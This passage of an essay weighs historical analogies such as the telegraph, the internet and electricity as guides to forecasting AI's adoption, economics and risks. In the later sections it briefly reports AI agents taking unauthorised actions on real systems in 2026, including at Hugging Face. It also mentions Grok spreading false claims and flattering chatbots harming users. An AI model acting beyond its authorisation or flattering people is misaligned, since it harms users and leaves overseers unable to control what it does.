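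Three of the four mistakes came from the cost of labour. *Telegraph* (2022) describes how skilled operators sent, received and retransmitted messages day and night, and messengers carried the printed copies to people's homes. Paying all these workers made telegrams expensive, so customers kept them short. Even in the busiest years, Americans sent only about two telegrams per person. Computers later did the operators' work for almost nothing, which removed the reason for charging by the word.

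The mistake about newspapers is more interesting because the telegraph did help them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Before the Web* credits it with the birth of the Associated Press and Reuters, and with bringing world news to local papers. But readers had no telegraph at home, so they had to buy a newspaper to get telegraphed news. The internet delivered news to readers directly and gave advertisers another place to advertise. American newspapers lost about four-fifths of their advertising revenue between 2005 and 2020.

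The forecaster would also have had to ignore enthusiasts' hopes that the telegraph, and later the internet, would bring world peace. Cerf (2018) wrote in *Early Internet history* that anyone who replaces "telegraph" with "internet" in Standage's book will recognise the hype of 1995 to 2000. The hype about the telegraph was therefore a much better guide to what people would say about the internet than to its effects.

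She might also have overlooked what each network replaced. Before the telegraph, news travelled no more than about 100 miles a day, according to Novel Investor's *The Victorian Internet by Tom Standage*. The Atlantic cable increased cotton exports by removing a delay of a week or more. By 1990 people could already telephone or fax another continent, so the internet could not remove that delay again. For most people it made messages much cheaper but not much faster.

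Some developments had no counterpart in the telegraph. It stored nothing for the public to search and ran no programs, so she would probably never have thought of a search engine or an app store.

Her five correct forecasts are less impressive than they look. Railways also brought new crimes, a stock market boom and a crash, and the forecast that wars would continue needs no analogy. Standage wrote after the web had arrived, so he knew which parallels would fit. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Victorian Internet* calls the parallels "catchy" but complains that they sometimes overshadow what was unique about the telegraph. Times Higher Education's reviewer suspects that people find such histories comforting because they suggest that nothing is really new.

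To avoid the mistakes, the forecaster would have needed to know that computers could relay messages without operators. That was public knowledge in 1990, but she would have learned it by studying computers, not the telegraph.

### Does it help to use analogies systematically?

Without a procedure, people tend to stop at the first analogy that suits them. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, give the example of an oil refinery planned for Eastport, Maine. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved it after comparing the site only with Milford Haven in Wales. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

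They also recount what happened when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues were designing a school course on decision-making. The team members expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one member, who had long experience of such projects, how similar teams had done. The member recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

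Green and Armstrong tested a procedure for drawing out this kind of knowledge. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the target situation and recruits experts who are likely to know of similar ones. Each expert lists as many analogies as possible, notes how each one resembles and differs from the target, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and says which possible outcome of the target best matches what happened in the analogy. The administrator then derives the forecast by a fixed rule, which in the study was to take the outcome matched to the analogy the expert had rated most similar.

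The experts predicted how eight real conflicts had ended. The researchers disguised past conflicts where necessary and threw out answers from experts who recognised them. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes, so the table includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

| Conflict | Guessing | Experts without the procedure | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telecommunications company | 25% | 0% | 8% |
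| Artists occupying a gallery to demand state money | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Athletes demanding 55% of revenues | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee contesting the downgrading of her job | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Manufacturer deciding whether to build new plants | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Appliance maker proposing a deal to supermarkets | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Two countries in a dispute over a dam | 33% | 50% | 92% |
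| Nurses demanding more pay | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

The averages come from 106 forecasts without the procedure and 97 with it. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. The published article, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), also reports that accuracy reached 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Discussing the problem with other people did not help.

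Most of the average improvement came from two conflicts, the athletes and the dam. Without them, the averages would be 36% for structured analogies and 31% for unaided experts. The researchers also did not assign experts to the two methods at random. The structured group included only people who could think of an analogy and were willing to fill in a longer questionnaire, so they may have already known more about the conflicts. But experts who tried the procedure and could think of no analogy did slightly better than the others in the unaided group, which is some evidence against this explanation.

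Forecasters' confidence did not make up for the lack of a good method. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that in a companion study, high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time, while low-confidence forecasts were right 41% of the time.

The results support listing several analogies and writing down the differences before making a forecast. But experts who did this were still wrong more often than right, even though they had a short list of answers to choose from and many similar disputes to learn from. Someone who predicts the consequences of superhuman AI from the telegraph has neither advantage.

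### Which technologies belong in the comparison?

A reference class is the set of past cases we use to estimate the chances of a new one. Every case belongs to many such sets, and they can give very different estimates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

An insurer estimating the risk of death for a 40-year-old mountaineer who doesn't smoke has to decide how much weight to give each trait, because 40-year-olds, mountaineers and non-smokers have different death rates. The insurer can use records of millions of lives to check which traits matter and how they combine. No comparable records exist for transformative technologies, so forecasters can't check in the same way which similarities between AI and the telegraph or the internet matter.

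If we group AI with the telegraph and the internet, the record is two successes out of two. If we add airships, fusion power and supersonic airliners, it is two out of five. Neither figure means much, because each depends on which technologies I choose to include.

The phrase "transformative technologies" makes this worse because, by definition, it covers only inventions that succeeded. Nobody could have put the telegraph in that class in 1842, when Congress could only have grouped it with other inventions whose promoters wanted public money. Most of those inventions came to nothing.

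Airships and fusion also failed in different ways, so airships belong in a comparison about adoption and fusion in one about feasibility. Airships worked, and German ones carried paying passengers across the Atlantic until the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, but they lost their customers to aeroplanes. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but no fusion plant sells electricity yet.

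Even careful people can choose very different classes for the same forecast. The claim that AI will do most office work within ten years is a forecast about computers, and about 80% of the computer forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list were accurate. It is also a forecast about how technology will affect the economy, and the three science fiction writers got only 35% of their long-range forecasts about the economy and culture right. It resembles Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast too, which failed.

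The wording of a question can also determine which past cases are used for comparison. Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to global warming, describing their target as "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (Gelman, 2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". If researchers search for past alarms, they may find mostly false ones, because people tend to remember a correct warning as a discovery. A search for past findings that most specialists accepted would produce a very different list.

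There is no complete solution to the problem of choosing a reference class, but forecasters can choose one before they look at the outcomes and try several to see whether the answer changes. They can also use Bartha's conditions to decide which similarities matter. If reasonable classes give probabilities anywhere from 10% to 80%, the analogies have not narrowed the question much.

### The dispute over analogies for AI

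People who worry about AI use many analogies besides the telegraph. The researcher Matthew Barnett collected ten, including nuclear weapons, an engineered virus and a superior alien species, in *Against most AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024). He thinks people often mistake these analogies for arguments, and that the analogies falsely suggest there is a detailed theory of how AI will behave.

Barnett criticizes, for example, a comparison that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra discussed between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young and still attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows a kindly raised creature could turn out to be dangerous, but sees no reason to think it shows how likely this is for AI.

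Barnett would accept analogies as evidence for a probability only if people looked for all the relevant cases instead of picking the ones that suit them. That condition also applies to people who pick the telegraph because it succeeded.

One commenter on the post said that most people need something concrete to think about, and suggested offering a rival analogy alongside each favoured one. Another pointed out that Barnett's own forecast, in which AI systems fit into society because people train them on human data and select them for good behaviour, also relies on informal judgment. Calling it a "straightforward extrapolation" hides the reasoning, whereas an analogy at least lets other people see what to criticise.

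That is a fair point about Barnett's forecast, but it doesn't make the chimpanzee better evidence. Both sides would learn more by studying AI systems. What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026 is much more direct evidence about whether such systems stay within their limits than any pet's behaviour is.

The political scientist Sophia Hatz is more favourable to historical comparisons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), she reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear technology. She argues that many of these works don't depend on the two technologies being closely alike. This is her response to critics, who often object that the two are too different because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of physical objects and AI is software with uses throughout the economy.

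Some analogies borrow concepts. For example, one proposal adapts mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed, to a world in which rival countries could sabotage each other's AI projects. Other analogies widen the range of policies people will consider. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, but it shows that governments once seriously discussed giving up control of a powerful technology.

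Hatz also says that the nuclear case can teach people what not to do, but this use of the analogy depends more on similarity between the two cases than her argument suggests. One study in her review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and warns against AI agreements that would preserve one country's dominance. Another also cites Cold War tensions, secrecy and domestic politics. The lesson applies to AI only if whatever caused the rejection in 1946 is present again.

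With a single precedent, it is very hard to find out which cause produced the outcome. Researchers call this the *n* = 1 problem, where *n* is the number of cases. Nobody can rerun 1946 with a fairer plan and the same Soviet government. The telegraph has the same weakness as a precedent, and adding the internet only raises *n* to 2.

Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, propose replacing broad comparisons, such as "AI is the new printing press", with more exact ones. They ask people to name the activity a technology affects, the principle by which it organises that activity, and the mechanism that puts the principle into practice. The telegraph, for instance, sped up news reports, but in commodity markets the same mechanism changed how people traded and speculated. Anyone who compares AI with the telegraph should therefore say which effect they mean.

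Some consequences of a technology follow from the mechanism itself, while others depend on people's choices. The printing press inevitably made it possible to produce thousands of identical copies, but the split in the Catholic Church also required translators and princes willing to protect the reformers.

Qadri and colleagues' main example for AI is finding information. A library catalogue points readers to a source, whereas a language model composes an answer from statistical patterns in its training text, so readers can lose track of where a claim came from. Qadri and colleagues think this loss results from how language models work, although they accept that having the system look up documents first can reduce it.

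Their method would have helped the forecaster of 1990, because it would have made her compare how the telegraph and the internet moved messages. But they have not tested whether it improves forecasts, and they admit that people can dispute which consequences are inevitable. In 1850, for example, a careful observer might well have thought that sending messages by electricity would always require someone who knew Morse code.

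## What the comparison between the internet and AI shows

In *Better Future through AI* (2019), Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues used the history of the web to forecast AI. They expected AI to go through the same four phases as the web had. Companies would agree on common standards, then make the technology easy enough for non-experts to use. Ordinary people would then build their own AI systems, and eventually AI would run much of the economy.

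AI has not followed that order. AI companies had agreed on few standards when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, yet anyone who could type could use it. Miikkulainen and colleagues also advised governments not to regulate what the public built with AI until regulation became absolutely necessary. They thought people would have made much less creative use of Facebook and YouTube if the rules for traditional media had applied to those sites. Someone who thinks social media did serious damage before governments acted could use the same history to argue for early regulation.

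People also cite the internet to predict that AI's critics will look foolish, that AI will spread slowly, or that its investors will lose most of their money. Others think AI is too different from the internet for these predictions to follow. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, says the fundamental question is whether AI is normal. But AI could be like the internet in how firms adopt it and quite unlike it in what it can do, so each prediction should be tested separately.

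### Do AI's critics resemble the internet's?

Krugman (2026) argued in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* that AI does nothing for most Americans. The economics writer Noah Smith disagreed in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*. He began with Krugman's 1998 forecast about the internet and the fax machine. He also cited a 2011 post in which Krugman wrote that American kitchens had changed little since 1957, and gave countertop microwaves, food processors and induction stoves as counterexamples. Smith thinks Krugman sometimes has a blind spot about the value of new technologies.

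A forecaster's record is some evidence about his next forecast, but only if the forecasts are alike. In 1998 Krugman expected little from the internet, but in June 2026 he said of AI that "even skeptics have to admit that it's really impressive" (Krugman 2026, *Talking With Azeem Azhar*). His complaint is about who benefits. He thinks companies are spending enormous sums and pushing up interest rates while creating very few jobs. He could have been badly wrong about how much the internet would matter and still be right about this.

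Smith doesn't rely on the old quotations either. Krugman had pointed out that spending on commercial construction was roughly flat despite the boom, and that construction work makes up only about a third of the cost of a data centre. Smith replied that the way to measure construction jobs is to count the jobs, not the spending. He also thought Krugman had ignored the benefits to consumers and to public finances. They will have to settle this disagreement with figures from 2026, and neither man's past views on the fax machine are relevant to it.

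Clifford Stoll wrongly thought the internet would matter much less than its promoters claimed. Many of AI's critics aren't repeating his mistake, since people who want to slow AI down often think it will matter too much. Krugman cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll from September 2026 in which only 28% of Americans wanted AI to move full speed ahead, which he finds astonishing after the "giddy optimism" of the 1990s.

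The companies' sales talk may be part of the reason. TIME's *What 1990s Internet History Tells Us About the AI Boom* (2025) notes that technology companies sold the internet in utopian language and that the AI industry is taking a different approach. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. According to Asianet Newsable's *Paul Krugman Explains Why Americans Are Turning Against AI*, Krugman thinks AI companies promoted such predictions to attract money and to frighten other businesses into buying. A junior accountant who opposes AI because she believes Amodei's warning is unlike Stoll, who did not believe the forecasts about the internet.

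The comparison fits better when critics say that AI is a toy. In an episode of the podcast from a16z, a venture capital firm, the presenter recalls that in 1991 a Cambridge researcher pointed a camera at a coffee pot so he could check for coffee before walking downstairs. The presenter says that people called this a gimmick, that it "in no small way became Netflix", and that every major wave of technology starts with uses that look trivial. But that claim leaves out the trivial uses that never led to anything.

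In an undated post, the same firm, a16z, extended the argument to other technologies. It quoted Stoll's essay and remarked that people were expressing similar scepticism about 3D printing, Bitcoin, robotics and the "internet of things" (everyday objects with an internet connection). The results have been mixed. Manufacturers use 3D printers to make hearing aids and aircraft parts, but few homes have one. People who bought Bitcoin early made fortunes, but hardly anyone buys groceries with it. Stoll's mistake was an equally good reason for optimism about all four, so it couldn't have helped anyone choose between them. The firm also had a reason to prefer optimism, because it invests in new technology.

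### Will AI spread as slowly as electricity did?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy as electricity and the internet did, but over decades. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI as a powerful tool they can control, rather than as something like a new species.

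The argument depends on separating several steps. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product. It is part of diffusion, the longer process in which whole industries change how they work. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses the model is an innovation, and diffusion means persuading law firms to use the tool everywhere.

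Each step can cause its own delay. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) describes two that affect products. Hospitals have tried AI that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it often failed in real use. Self-driving cars need experience of rare events, such as a box falling off the lorry in front. Organisations can also be slow to adopt better technology that already exists. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

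Such delays can last for decades, as they did with electricity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power in American factories. Owners who bought one often used it to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. By 1920 electric motors supplied more than half of factory power.

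Generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, spread faster at first than the internet did. Pew's surveys found that 14% of American adults were online in 1995 and about half in 2000. Narayanan's 2025 slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give a figure of 40% of American adults for generative AI within three years of ChatGPT's release. But they also report that people were using it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

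User counts can therefore mislead. Enthusiasts often share a chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Facebook or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a social network is little use until your friends join, and that Netflix began with a limited stock and charged a subscription. ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later. Almost a year after it first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day.

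They make a similar point about doctors. Most American doctors said in a survey that they used AI, but this included having it transcribe their notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

More recent figures still show a gap between using AI and benefiting from it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published the same month, found that 40% of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases of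 finished software by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026).

Some of the people in these counts may not want AI. Krugman thinks a growing share of its use isn't voluntary, since employers require it and Google has built it into search. Unlike a family that paid for a computer and a monthly internet connection in 1996, an office worker whose employer switches on an AI assistant hasn't shown that they want the technology.

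The missing cost also helps explain why AI seems to be arriving so quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that people who got dial-up internet in the 1990s usually waited for computers to become cheaper, practised at work or at a friend's house, and then found few websites to visit, so they had years to learn. A new AI feature can reach everybody on the same day, so people have to decide at once whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed the feeling of speed as a cognitive bias but later decided they had been wrong. They still think instant access has made diffusion only slightly faster.

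Electricity is a good comparison because the delay came from the need to reorganise work, which plausibly applies to AI too. But AI could shorten the delay by helping with the reorganisation, whereas electric motors couldn't help redesign a factory. A manager can ask an AI system to draft new procedures and write the software that connects it to the company's records. The manager still has to get colleagues, customers and sometimes regulators to agree.

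Zuckerman, who wrote the Prospect article, accepts most of the argument but worries about the word "normal", because it implies that AI will behave in ways people understand. For about a day in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered most questions, even on unrelated subjects such as the weather, with false claims about a genocide of white farmers in South Africa. Watters (2026) rejects the word in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

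Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Zuckerman more than their title suggests. They say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and that the social effects of powerful technologies are hard to predict. For example, most observers did not foresee that flattering chatbots would harm some users' mental health. Many predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor say has not happened.

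They have also qualified their view. The original essay rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff. In a footnote to their September 2025 guide, they admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs better AI. By July 2026 this qualification was part of the main argument. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference that the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

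In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades. Mounk recalled somebody in Silicon Valley who pointed at a green field in 2017 and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. Mounk agreed that such forecasts were naive, but said that a change on the scale of electricity still sounded fairly abnormal to him. On this reading, slow adoption is an argument against forecasts with early dates, but it leaves open how large the change will eventually be.

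### Will AI investors lose money as internet investors did?

In *Technology Bubbles*, Krugman (2025) also uses technological history to warn investors about AI. He describes an earlier boom in which companies spent heavily on a new technology and investors bid up their shares. The enthusiasts were right that the technology would transform the economy, but he points out that the companies leading a transformation don't necessarily profit from it.

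The forum post *Criticism of AI hypes* quotes the historian Thomas Haigh, who makes the same point about railways. Railways transformed the United States in the later nineteenth century, but overexcited European investors paid for far too many of them, and J. P. Morgan built his fortune by buying up struggling lines cheaply in the 1880s. Haigh thinks AI investors will surely be disappointed even if the technology lives up to the hype, because investors in the hottest areas always are. "Always" is too strong, since somebody who bought Amazon shares when the company went public in 1997 and kept them through the crash did extremely well.

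The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s shows that investors can be right about a technology and still lose money. Telephone companies laid millions of miles of fibre, partly because executives believed internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. It was actually doubling about once a year, which was still very fast. Several companies had each built enough capacity for a market they expected to dominate, so the price of sending data collapsed. WorldCom, one of the largest, went bankrupt in 2002. Later internet companies and their users benefited from the cheap capacity.

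AI spending is now very large compared with what customers pay for AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% on the previous year, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware). Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) both relied on unnamed sources. If both figures are right, the two leading AI companies together bring in about $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four companies originally planned to spend.

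That doesn't show that the investment will fail. A data centre can earn money for several years, and the four giants also rent computers to many other customers. Revenue is also growing quickly. OpenAI's was a little over $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, far more than the online grocer Webvan ever took in.

The presenter of the a16z podcast asks whether people who call AI a bubble have forgotten what a real one looks like. This is partly fair, because the biggest spenders today have very profitable businesses besides AI and could survive a large loss. But some of the companies at the centre of the dot-com boom were also profitable. Cisco made plenty of money selling network equipment in 2000, until many of its telephone and internet company customers ran out of cash. Companies that sell chips and data centres to the AI industry depend on their customers in the same way.

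A crash might also leave less useful infrastructure behind this time. Fibre laid in 1999 could still carry data twenty years later, whereas AI chips become outdated within several years. The data centre buildings and their power connections should last longer.

In *Why Aren't We Partying Like It's 1999?*, Krugman says that the AI boom has done less for workers than the internet boom did. Unemployment is about what it was in 1999, but employers are hiring few people and few workers are quitting, which usually means that they doubt they could find another job. He attributes this mainly to uncertainty about government policy. Workers might therefore be gloomy even if AI were not harming them.

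A collapse in share prices would not show that AI doesn't work. People kept going online after the crash of 2000. But a collapse could delay AI more than that crash delayed the internet. Much of the internet's growth after 2000 came from people using cables that were already in the ground, while AI companies have relied on ever more computing power to train each generation of models. If investors stopped paying for that computing power, forecasts of much more capable systems might come true later than expected, or not at all.

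### What if AI helps to build its successors?

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, thinks comparisons with electricity and the internet leave out what matters most about AI. He answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, where recursive self-improvement was one of the main points of disagreement. The forum post *ai is not normal technology* (2026) discusses many of the same points with another year's evidence.

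The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) says in *AI is not a normal technology* that the disagreement comes down to whether AI can keep acquiring abilities until it does everything a person can do, only better. The blogger has yet to hear a reason why any particular task, including managing other AI systems, would be beyond AI. One method for teaching AI a task is to pay people to record themselves doing it and add the recordings to the training data.

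This method works best where somebody can already do the task well and a recording captures how. It is less clear that the method would teach an AI system to choose a good research question, since it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. People still pay to watch human chess players, although a program on a phone can beat any of them. This counts against the blogger's other claim, that it is "almost tautological" that no jobs would be left if AI could do everything better.

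Earlier communications networks helped research too. The internet's engineers used it to circulate proposals for its own design, but people had to write the proposals. AI companies now claim that their systems do part of that work. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its AI system Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it said that Claude had written over 80% of the code it added to its products and systems in May.

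That September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that could, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

Outside tests are less impressive. Narayanan and Kapoor's August 2026 essay "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", listed in *At a glance*, draws on two case studies. Kirgis and colleagues, who describe the studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave AI agents questions from research papers that had not yet come out. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both sets of results. Two cases are very few, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a theory to defend, but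 the verdicts came from the scientists who knew the questions best.

If AI were already speeding up AI research a great deal, AI should be improving faster. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the score rose by 17 points, or about 16 points a year. That is fast, but hardly a sustained acceleration. The effect could still appear later, since the research that Claude led in August would mostly affect later models.

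Arithmetic gives another reason why a large share of AI-led work need not speed up research much. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest as slowly as before, research goes at most

1 / (1 − *s*)

times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With a share of 26%, the limit is about 1.35 times the old speed. With 80% it is 5 times, and with 99% it is 100 times. Anthropic's 26% isn't a share of working hours and Claude doesn't work instantly, so these figures are only a rough guide. They do show that progress might look ordinary for a long time and then speed up sharply as AI took over the last few parts of the job.

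Narayanan and Kapoor expect some parts to remain slow because many of the limits on AI come from outside the technology. Theahura would presumably answer that AI could do those parts too. I think that depends on whether the delay comes from a lack of skill. Better AI could end a shortage of good programmers, but it could not by itself make patients in a drug trial recover sooner or repeal a law that requires a doctor's signature. AI research seems more likely than medicine to change quickly because much of the research happens on computers inside one company, although its experiments still need time on expensive chips.

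AI can also act in ways that a telegraph can't. In 2026 AI agents took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. A partial precedent from the internet is the worm that Robert Morris, a graduate student, released in November 1988. It spread by itself to several thousand computers and brought many of them to a halt. But it could break in only by the few methods Morris had written into it, whereas an AI agent can try something that nobody planned.

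Jerry Kaplan, who discussed these incidents with Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, thinks people have drawn the wrong conclusion from them. He had earlier blamed a badly designed test. Even if he is right, the incidents are a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Companies run tests while they are still developing a system, so slow adoption by customers doesn't protect against a test that goes wrong.

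Outsiders are at least getting more to check. According to the newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI has published a measure of how well its underlying models predict text over time and suggested using it to track progress. A sudden improvement in that measure would be better evidence of self-improvement than the share of code that AI writes.

### Where the differences matter

People could learn from their mistakes with the telegraph and the internet. When the Atlantic cable of 1858 failed, engineers laid a better one. The Morris worm led to the first organised team for responding to such attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to take a similar approach to AI, which they call resilience, by being ready to adapt to harms nobody foresaw. Miikkulainen and colleagues also wanted to watch and learn before regulating.

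This approach works only if people can recover from the first serious failure. The two sides disagree about whether AI could do irreversible damage. The telegraph and the internet offer little evidence about this, because neither could have escaped human control. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison for that danger, but a poor one for how quickly offices will adopt AI.

The table lists the main differences. The entries for AI describe systems in 2026, except those about dangers that people still dispute.

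| Property | Telegraph | Internet | AI | Forecasts that the difference affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to adopt | No equipment to buy, but customers paid by the word | In the 1990s, a computer and a monthly fee | Little or nothing for people already online, but firms must reorganise work to gain much | Adoption: first use can spread faster than it did for the internet, while profits may still come slowly |
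| Need for infrastructure | Wires and trained operators on every route | Telephone lines at first, then fibre and broadband | Existing networks, plus data centres, chips and electricity | Feasibility and adoption: a loss of funding could delay better systems. Also forecasts of investors' returns |
| Ability to act | None | Runs programs that people wrote, including worms | Agents can carry out long tasks by steps that nobody specified | Consequences: misuse, accidents and loss of control |
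| Effect on further research | Scientists exchanged news faster | Scientists shared papers, data and code | Writes code and runs experiments, mostly under supervision | Feasibility: how soon much more capable systems arrive. If research speeds up greatly, all later dates change |
| Possible irreversible harm | Very little directly, though armies used it | Mostly damage that people could repair | Disputed, up to human extinction | Consequences: whether people can safely wait and correct mistakes afterwards |
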